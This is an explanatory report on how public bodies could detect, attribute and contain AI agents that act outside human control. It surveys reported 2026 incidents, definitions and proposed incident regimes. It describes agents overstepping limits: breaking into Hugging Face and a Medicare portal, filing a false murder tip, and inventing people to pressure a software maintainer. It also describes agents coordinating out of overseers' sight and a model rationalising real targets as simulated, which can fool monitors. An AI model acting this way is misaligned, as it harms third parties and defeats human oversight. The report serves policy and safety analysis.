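# Public bodies for monitoring and containing AI agents that act outside human control

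## What counts as an agent out of control, and what a response body would do

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. The model itself only produces text. The surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email. It then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step. Companies use agents mainly to write software and deal with customers.

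A person can decide whether to act on a chatbot's bad answer, but when an agent goes wrong, it has already acted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise says that an agent's failure can do harm before anyone has a chance to step in. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. No single public body is plainly responsible for finding and stopping such agents. Whether there should be one depends first on what it would respond to.

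### Control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026, three US agencies gave this kind of event an official name in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train and test agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, however capable the system is. An executive order told federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

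Under the agencies' definition, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody, whether the operator or an attacker, instructed, and those actions breach limits the operator set to define the task or to keep it under human oversight. The limits can be implicit, since an operator who asks an agent to tidy a shared folder will rarely have written down that it must leave the payroll alone. An incident does not have to harm outsiders, so an agent that switched off its own logging inside a laboratory would qualify.

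A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports OpenAI's November 2026 disclosure that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. This looks like a near-miss, though one could fairly argue that writing the scripts was already a significant uninstructed action. The definition sets no threshold for "significant", and the agencies leave severity scores to future work.

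The word "uninstructed" excludes a large class of events. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or document, and the agent reads it and follows it. In a backdoored model, someone has added a hidden trigger during training. NIST, NSA and CISA treat whatever an agent does under either influence as instructed. The National Law Review's test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The agencies give little argument for the exclusion, but one plausible reason is that police and security teams already know how to look for the person behind an injection. The repair also differs, because engineers need to keep hostile text away from the agent after an injection, but need to find out why the model acted as it did after an uninstructed action.

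In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. Mitiga sells security services, but the complaint has practical force. A company whose systems an agent has just entered cannot tell whether the agent was hijacked or acted without instructions, because both may leave identical traces in its logs. Telling them apart requires a record of what the agent read before it acted, which the victim does not have. A response body would probably have to respond to both kinds of event and sort them later.

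The agencies also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident, the AI system is the source. An earlier official work, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), set out the roles AI can play in an incident, and the working definition at that point covered AI as the victim or target. One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. The July attack, for example, was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

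But many control incidents would involve no break-in. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making payments, all without authority. If an agent that holds a company's bank login sends money somewhere nobody told it to, it hasn't hacked anything, and a cyber-defence agency might reasonably say the matter is outside its remit. NIST seems to have noticed this problem. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering two parts for its main incident-response guide, one for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible second for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

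### Loss of control

Loss of control is far more serious than any of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". To get there, a system would have to do three things together over an extended period: hide what it was doing, carry out long plans in the real world and defeat attempts to regain control. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities against its overseers, and a setting that gave it the access to do so.

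No incident disclosed so far meets that standard. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the July attack the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models, but people were still able to stop the agents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, sort events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but fall below the economic threshold at which US agencies count something as a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means permanent catastrophe, up to human extinction. The 2026 incidents look like deviations, though Stix and colleagues wrote before they happened and say that the boundaries between categories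 are inexact.

The safety report, published in February 2026, described sustained autonomous operation by agents as still out of reach. That assessment is somewhat dated, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, reached much the same conclusion. It said the evidence concerned component abilities and did not show that current systems could cause full loss of control.

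Not everyone accepts such a high bar. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a Hindustan Times conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and pointed to the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, sets a lower bar in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel considers control lost once people can no longer *reliably* steer, limit or halt a system that acts on its own, so stopping one by luck does not count as control.

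Much of this dispute is about words, but the choice of definition affects planning. Stix and colleagues worry that loose usage will produce false alarms and lead officials to ignore warnings. An overly strict definition could instead lead a response body to wait for a catastrophe before it considers itself responsible. The strict term should be reserved for agents that can no longer be shut down, while a response body's duties should begin at the much lower threshold of a control incident.

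### What "rogue" means

Newspapers often call these agents "rogue", as in The Indian Express's *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*. The word means that an agent acted outside its limits, whatever its motive. People who have studied the same events disagree sharply about whether there was a motive. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* describes the July attack as "obedience, not rebellion", because the agents broke out to complete their task. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more worried, because it finds that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

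A response body can work without settling this, because the US definition depends on what the agent did and whether anyone told it to. The agent's purpose does affect the response in one respect, which is whether it is working against the people trying to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates "adversarial" cases from "accidental" ones for this reason, since an adversary adapts to each new measure. Responders can judge this from the agent's conduct too. If they shut down a server and the agent opens another elsewhere, that is strong evidence that it is working against them.

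### Seven tasks and an invented case

Gruetzemacher's sequence for handling an incident is detection, verification, containment, neutralisation and recovery, which follows the standard order for computer security incidents. A public body must also do two more things. After verification, it must attribute the agent to an operator, because a government, unlike a company dealing with its own agent, may not know whose it is. After recovery, it must investigate so that other operators can learn from what happened.

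In an invented case, a developer is testing an agent on a long programming task, and the agent runs short of computing power. In a public code repository it finds a login that an employee of a small engineering firm posted by mistake. Without being told to, it uses the firm's account to rent forty servers from a cloud company abroad, copies its harness onto them and continues the task. The model stays on the developer's computers, and the copied harness reaches it over the internet with an access key.

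Three parties could each detect part of the incident. The engineering firm may notice an unusual login or, weeks later, an unusual bill. The cloud company can see a small customer suddenly renting forty servers. The developer can see calls to its model from unfamiliar addresses, if someone there is checking. Each of these signs also has an ordinary explanation, which makes the incident hard to recognize, and the state sees nothing until one of the three reports it. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

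A response body would verify that an agent was responsible, because a thief mining cryptocurrency on a stolen account would look much the same to the cloud company. The files on the rented servers could show which it was, and so could the developer's trajectory, the step-by-step record of what the model read, wrote and did. The victim's own login records are also useful because the agent did not write them. The TechRadar piece advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to check it against logs that the agent cannot reach.

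The response body can't attribute the agent to its developer from the name on the account, which leads to the wrong company. The address that the servers keep contacting does lead to the developer, and the cloud company can find it in its network records. Only the developer can then match the access key to a particular test. Each of these steps requires one company to share information about a customer with another. Since the cloud company is abroad, the developer's home state may have to ask a foreign government for help.

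Containment means stopping the agent from acting or spreading further, even if some copies remain. The developer can act fastest by cancelling the access key, which would leave the forty servers with no model to call. The cloud company can suspend the servers. The engineering firm can change its password, which may prevent new rentals but leave the existing servers running. Switching off one server achieves very little. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, people at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said more generally that responders may have to cut off permissions as well as machines, because agents reach many tools and services.

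This step depends heavily on where the model runs. If the agent had copied a complete model onto the rented servers, the developer's switch would have no effect, and only the staff of a foreign cloud company, who did not know about the test, could stop it.

Neutralisation removes the remaining copies, access and causes so that containment can safely end. Without it, as Gruetzemacher points out, lifting containment recreates the conditions from before. Here the cloud company has to save an image of the disks for investigators, then delete the harness from forty servers. The developer has to search for other keys and accounts that the agent picked up, and pause similar agents, which might do the same thing. Under the US guidance, as TechRadar reads it, a laboratory should revoke the credentials it controls, so the victim, the engineering firm, has to cancel its own.

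In the restore stage, the firm gets its account back, and somebody has to pay for the servers. The developer may want to restart its test. Under the federal guidance, as summarised by the National Law Review, it should first show that the strengthened controls would have caught this incident, for instance by replaying it. Restoring service is a small job in this case, but it would be a large one if the cloud company had shut down a whole data centre as a precaution.

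*Investigate.* The developer holds the model and the record of the agent's actions, the cloud company holds the disk images and network records, and the firm holds its login history. Some of this evidence expires, and TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. Rerunning the test may not help much, because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, a difficulty the NIST workshop also raised. The party with the best evidence also has the most to lose from it, which is the usual argument for an outside investigator.

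The state cannot shut down an agent itself here, but it can compel the people who can to do so, and to hand over records they would rather keep.

Existing services hold parts of that power. In ordinary emergencies, police respond first, secure the scene, gather evidence that a court will accept and look for whoever is responsible, with warrants where the law requires them. In most democracies, armed forces have a limited role at home, providing people, transport or engineering when a civilian authority lacks them and asks for help. Their main work is defence against threats from abroad, which in some countries includes operations on foreign computer networks. Public health agencies spend most of their time monitoring disease through reports from doctors and laboratories. They also confirm what an illness is, trace contacts and advise or order isolation, and they can do all of this even when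 nobody has broken the law.

Police could obtain the account records for the forty servers, but the records would not lead them to a thief. If the foreign government refused to help, a military cyber unit might be able to reach the servers, but this would do some diplomatic damage. The public health practice of pooling weak reports from many places fits the first task best, since none of the three companies had enough evidence alone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern.

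## What the incidents of 2026 show about detection and notification

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, each agent was in a test or a training run, and the organisation running it could switch it off. Stopping the agents was easier than noticing what they had done and telling the people affected, which took far longer. In one case, those people waited more than a year to be told.

### The attack on Hugging Face

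Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well a model can break into computers, and stopped the runs. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had saved. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the logins, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental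 attack*). The two companies had been in contact since 17 July, each with part of the evidence, without discovering the connection.

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an evaluation but advised that nobody needed to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised system offline. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed and did not act on. That seems fair for June, but on 5 July staff did act, although they repaired the software and did not address the agents' behaviour. An outside body could hardly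 have caught what OpenAI's own responders had examined and dismissed, unless the company had to report near-misses.

An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI took ten days from the alert of 19 July to shut down that model and closely related ones. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work with these models was shut down, but OpenAI then found another version handling a little traffic and switched it off on 29 July. In describing its initial response, OpenAI names its lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and several affected firms, but no public authority.

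Three outside researchers later examined what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026). But Fortune notes in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI asked the team to look only at 7–13 July. All the early warnings fall outside that week. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them itself, but nobody independent has checked that part of its account.

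### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending for an internal test. It read some non-public files, which contained no patient records as far as OpenAI and the government can tell.

Nobody in Australia noticed when an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI found the access while searching through billions of old runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had written it up by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian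 prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

The email went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where a researcher might reasonably report a flaw in a government website. But OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw that OpenAI was reporting to get in, and a report of an intrusion needs to reach someone who can start an investigation the same day.

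Services Australia's security team opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox. The team spent two working days confirming that the flaw was real. On the evening of 15 September it told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber-defence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether Services Australia had brought in the institute. It had not, and the staffer suggested doing so soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

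Services Australia had rated the incident "low impact", which probably described the damage correctly. But a scale that measures only damage will give the same rating to a minor data leak by a teenager and to an agent that breaks into a government server on its own initiative. The agency's head of information security also wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach unless both sides consented. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September.

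The official accounts disagree on one point, the agent's contact with three other Australian websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that in September the deputy prime minister described this contact as "entirely normal". But according to the timeline drawn from the tabled documents, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. Ministers may not have known this when they first spoke.

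### Break-ins during tests at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic began reading transcripts on 23 July, saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It found that three Claude models had each been involved in an incident, the earliest in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's announcement on 30 July.

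Anthropic later added a fourth case. One outside partner had built the evaluations in all four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In the test, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Another put a malicious package into a public software library. These cases are hard to classify under the US definition of a control incident because the operator had asked for an attack and was mistaken only about where it would take place, though that distinction would have mattered little to the company whose website was attacked.

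Even counting from the last day of April, 84 days passed before Anthropic began to look. It says that it has notified everyone affected.

Google's case is much less well documented. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test in May, according to a Ukrainian-language article on bzh.life, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The article mentions this only in passing and does not say who noticed or when the companies learned of it. It calls the case the first of its kind, which does not fit with Anthropic's incidents in April.

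### A false tip to the police

At 11.27 pm on 18 July, a Claude model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to remember seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. In a report quoted by The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic explained that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. Any ban on giving false evidence in a murder case was therefore implicit at best.

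The Philadelphia police website's filter marked the AI-generated homicide tip as spam, so no detective saw it. That prevented any harm, but it also left the department with no reason to ask who had sent it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, stopped the test and told the police on 7 October, according to Fox 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

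The same review found older cases. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted 19 US visa applications through the State Department's website in August 2025 and another in May 2026. Anthropic told officials about the applications on 8 October 2026. The department never processed them because all 20 were incomplete, according to a spokesman cited in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

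### Where the time went

The table splits each delay into the time the operator took to discover the incident and the time it then took to tell the victim. Sums with several parts add the days in each month. For the visa forms, only the month is public, so the count runs from the last day of that month.

| Case | Agent acted | Operator found out | Operator told the victim | Days to discovery | Days from discovery to notice | Total days |
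|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 20 − 11 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 12 + 31 + 12 = 55 at most | 19 + 10 = 29 at least | 12 + 31 + 31 + 10 = 84 |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 13 + 31 + 28 = 72 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 72 + 9 = 81 |
| Visa form, 2026 | May | late September | 8 October | about 4 months | under 3 weeks | 30 + 31 + 31 + 30 + 8 = 130 at least |
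| Visa forms, 2025 | August 2025 | late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | about 13 months | under 3 weeks | 365 + 30 + 8 = 403 at least |

The well-known figure of 84 days for Medicare counts from the US date of the break-in, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email, 10 September. In Australia the break-in happened on 19 June, so the gap is 83 days in Australian time.

Discovery took most of the time in every case. A legal deadline for reporting, which would normally start once the operator knows, could have saved up to 29 days for Medicare and nine for Philadelphia. It would not have shortened the 72 days in which the false tip sat unread in Anthropic's records. Hugging Face learned the truth much sooner than the others, partly because it had announced the attack itself and had its own evidence to compare.

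The attack led OpenAI to search its old runs, where it found the Medicare break-in. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's review, which Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes as the source of the October cases. OpenAI's own alert of 19 July might have led to the same reviews without Hugging Face's announcement. Most of these incidents had been in company records for weeks or months, and the companies found them only once they had a reason to look.

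Both developers have since tried to shorten the first delay. Anthropic has built a classifier, an automatic filter that watches a test as it runs. When a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). OpenAI's plan includes stronger alerts and monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

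### The UK's own incident

In one case the operator was itself a public body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests AI models. AISI was running a cyber exercise in late July when agents began to act against real people. In the most serious sequence described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

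The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They could act this fast because AISI owned the machines, knew which test was running and had the transcripts. A government that receives an email about somebody else's agent has none of these advantages. But even AISI took three days to notice, because it had no system for monitoring the test as it ran.

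AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Few customers use AI agents under conditions like those in the exercise, so this figure is not the rate at which agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and told them to break into a simulated network. The agents were not specifically told to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to think that the task had no solution within the rules.

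The runs were also not statistically independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public places and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. The overall rate also depends heavily on which models AISI tested and how often. Nine of 43 runs were affected for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), one of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of 44 for the other five models combined. Running those five more often would have lowered the overall rate even if no model behaved better.

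None of this makes the result harmless. AISI notes that such configurations have been common practice in testing, and in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything needed to solve the task properly. A more charitable explanation is that the agent believed its targets were fictional. One agent judged it more likely that the website was real, according to reasoning quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but apparently still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

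A follow-up study weakens that excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and reran it on the model. Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar but less marked results. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may therefore let an attack through because the model plausibly states that nothing is real.

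### Who investigated afterwards

Australia has gone furthest, setting up a government taskforce to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents, while ASD helped with a forensic investigation. The taskforce is also considering whether anyone broke the law and whether to refer the matter to police. The documents became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them in parliament. They revealed delays by the government as well as by OpenAI, and a developer's report would not have included those delays. Information Age writes that the affair has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

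The Philadelphia police met Anthropic the day after hearing about the false tip, and brought in the city's law department. The city also plans to explore new regulatory protections at the local, state and federal levels, according to Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*. The police were both the victim and the authority that would normally investigate. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* points out that Pennsylvania's law against false reports applies to "a person" who knowingly makes one. It is unclear who that would be here.

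The US government responded through its new Super Intelligence Force, a unit that President Trump created to oversee AI development and safety. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, officials announced that they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with incidents involving their models. PJ Media notes that the unit named no penalty for companies that fail to comply. The unit also relayed Anthropic's assurance that the activity had stopped, but gave no indication that it had checked.

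A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own team had much less access during its six days at OpenAI, and a company could refuse to grant more unless an authority required it.

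### Counting incidents

The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. These include agents that broke out of tests, acted against their users' intentions or faked their results. Probably far fewer would concern a response body, since an agent that lies about whether its program works is a nuisance to its user but would rarely call for a public response.

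The developers report narrower figures. OpenAI announced six further incidents in September. Anthropic's first search covered more than 141,000 runs and found three break-ins, or one for every 47,000 runs. Its later search covered 481 million transcripts and brought the total to four, or one for every 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500, even though the total rose, because the later search included a vast number of transcripts from tests in which a break-in was never likely.

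The unit of counting causes just as much trouble. The Hugging Face attack was one incident, but 700 agents took part. Anthropic's model attacked the same company's website in four runs, which count as one incident. AISI describes the same few days as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. Adding these numbers together gives a meaningless total. A response body would first have to choose a unit. It would then have to collect the number of agent runs, sorted by the kind of task and the agents' access, from the developers, who are the only ones with those figures.

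### Cases that nobody has found

The known incidents come mostly from developers that kept detailed transcripts and searched them. AISI also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts after its own incident, looking for anything it might have missed. Businesses that run their own agents may not keep comparable records. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing, but nobody has described a search of ordinary use on the scale of Anthropic's and OpenAI's searches of their own runs, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that the behaviour doesn't occur there.

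Outside observers can apparently detect an agent's attack occasionally, but they may only be able to guess who operates the agent. The research lab Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website and presumed that the agents were OpenAI's, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. In the Hugging Face case, only the operator's own files settled who was operating the agents.

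None of these incidents has shown what a state would do about an agent that its developer could not stop. OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down the family of research models behind most of the Hugging Face attack, even though they were all on systems it controlled. The Australian government took its own portal offline 88 days after the break-in. If the agent had still been running on servers that OpenAI could not reach, the government would have needed someone with the technical means and legal authority to reach them, and it spent its first week establishing whether the email was true.

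## Proposals for a body to monitor and contain agents

Most proposals for a response body were written before the incidents of 2026, so they relied on guesses about how an agent would get past its limits, who would notice and how quickly a company would admit it. The incidents show that the most detailed proposal was partly wrong. It would have the body look for problems in models already released to the public, but the known cases began in tests and training runs.

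### An incident regime for national security

Ortega (2025) made that proposal at Apollo Research in March 2025, in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. It outlines a US law for developers of the most capable models and has three phases.

In the first phase, before anything goes wrong, a developer that wants to release a model has to write a "national security case", a document that argues step by step that the model does not threaten national security. The top claim might be that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims support it, for example that the model can't help a technically able amateur find and exploit flaws in real software, and test results support those narrower claims. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. Suppose the developer has claimed that its model can't help an amateur intercept traffic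 on critical infrastructure, and then finds an amateur using it to intercept traffic at an electricity substation. The developer has to report this because it shows that the claim is false.

Ortega prefers this to the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. The staff on call may not know whether an attack on a water plant could plausibly lead to a disaster, but they can compare the attack with a claim their company has already written. This definition also covers near-misses, since an event can disprove a claim without hurting anyone.

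Ortega acknowledges that developers could reduce what they have to report by claiming less. To close this loophole, he suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims. He leaves open how strongly an event must count against a claim before the developer has to report it.

In the second phase, the developer must notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The developer would call a phone line staffed day and night, or send a short form describing the events, their effects and the steps taken so far. If the danger is ongoing, the agency contains it, either directly or by coordinating companies and other parts of government.

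In the third phase, once the danger has passed, the agency can demand documents, logs and access to the model, including some of its internal workings, to find out why the incident happened. It can then order changes at every relevant developer, including those that had no incident.

Ortega works through an invented example. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid, and reports this after six hours. The agency warns the grid company and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days after the report, its investigators begin to study the logs. They find that the attacker used a new trick to get past the model's filter, so the agency makes all developers test their models against that trick.

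This example has a human attacker, so it would not be a control incident under the US definition. This matters because the regime would have missed most of the agents that acted without instructions in 2026. Ortega requires a security case only for publicly released models. An internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so there would have been no security case containing claims that the attack could weaken.

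He notes that the law could in principle cover models in internal use, and the design looks much better with that change. OpenAI would presumably have had to claim that agents could not leave their test environment. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. That would have disproved the claim and started the 24-hour clock 46 days before the attack. Nobody would have had to judge how serious the behaviour was, which OpenAI's staff got wrong in June.

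The proposed duty is to tell only one government, which would leave another gap. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in by 12 August, so a US agency might have heard by 13 August, four weeks before Services Australia did. The proposal would not require that agency to tell Australia.

### How well the comparisons hold

Ortega justifies each part of his regime by pointing to US rules for nuclear power, dangerous pathogens or aviation. He groups these with advanced AI as "security-critical" sectors, in which the worst case could kill thousands of people within months. He accepts that the AI systems of early 2025 did not appear to pose such a danger. A shared worst case is a good reason to give an agency compulsory powers, but it does not show that the same procedures will work for AI, and he offers little evidence on how well they work in the industries they come from.

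The comparison with nuclear power is strongest for near-misses. A plant must report certain faults to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, even if no radiation has escaped. In 2024 the operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment system had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor would melt down.

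But a nuclear plant stays in one place, and its instruments usually show when a safety system has failed. OpenAI and Anthropic found many of their incidents by searching old transcripts, and a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't speed up the search. Ortega mentions in passing a different nuclear precedent that might have helped more. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC stationed at least two of its own staff at every plant. Inspectors on site can look for things the operator has missed.

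The closest parallel with pathogens is an escape from a laboratory. A laboratory must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an engineered organism gets out of containment, even if nobody falls ill. An agent that leaves its test environment is a similar event, and it is sensible to require a report whether or not the agent has done any damage yet. The comparison gives less support to Ortega's design when it comes to containing an escape. His example is Singapore's response to the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease. The government began quarantining people within a month of the first case and stopped the outbreak within 11 weeks. As he concedes, this was not a laboratory leak, and a government with powers over a whole population is very different from a regulator of laboratories.

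The same is true of his nuclear example, Three Mile Island, where the governor of Pennsylvania announced the partial evacuation about 56 hours after the accident. Aviation is his only American example in which a regulator did the containing. On 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. It could do that because air traffic controllers were already in contact with the airliners, but no government has a comparable channel to every AI agent.

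Aviation also separates investigation from rule-making. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot make rules. The FAA makes them, such as the one requiring reinforced cockpit doors after 2001. Ortega's agency would do both jobs and might also approve security cases. Combining these roles would save time, but after an incident the agency would have to ask whether it should have approved the case. His comparisons make a good argument for compulsory reporting and investigation, but they give much less support to having the agency that receives the reports also run the containment.

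### Plans that begin with loss of control

Other proposals start from a much worse event, the loss of control of an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the US research organisation RAND, found that governments and developers had no common way to recognise warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking.

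The recommendations give tasks to many organisations. Developers should write procedures for raising the alarm, rehearse them and prepare containment measures that work quickly. Governments should agree on a definition, share information about large computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider making reports compulsory. RAND's summary of the recommendations names no lead agency. This arrangement could work well if the developer is competent and willing to help, but the recommendations identify nobody with the power to give orders to a developer that is neither.

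According to Gruetzemacher, Boudreaux and colleagues argue in a second RAND report from 2025 that planning a response is urgent, and they outline what institutions would need to have in place first.

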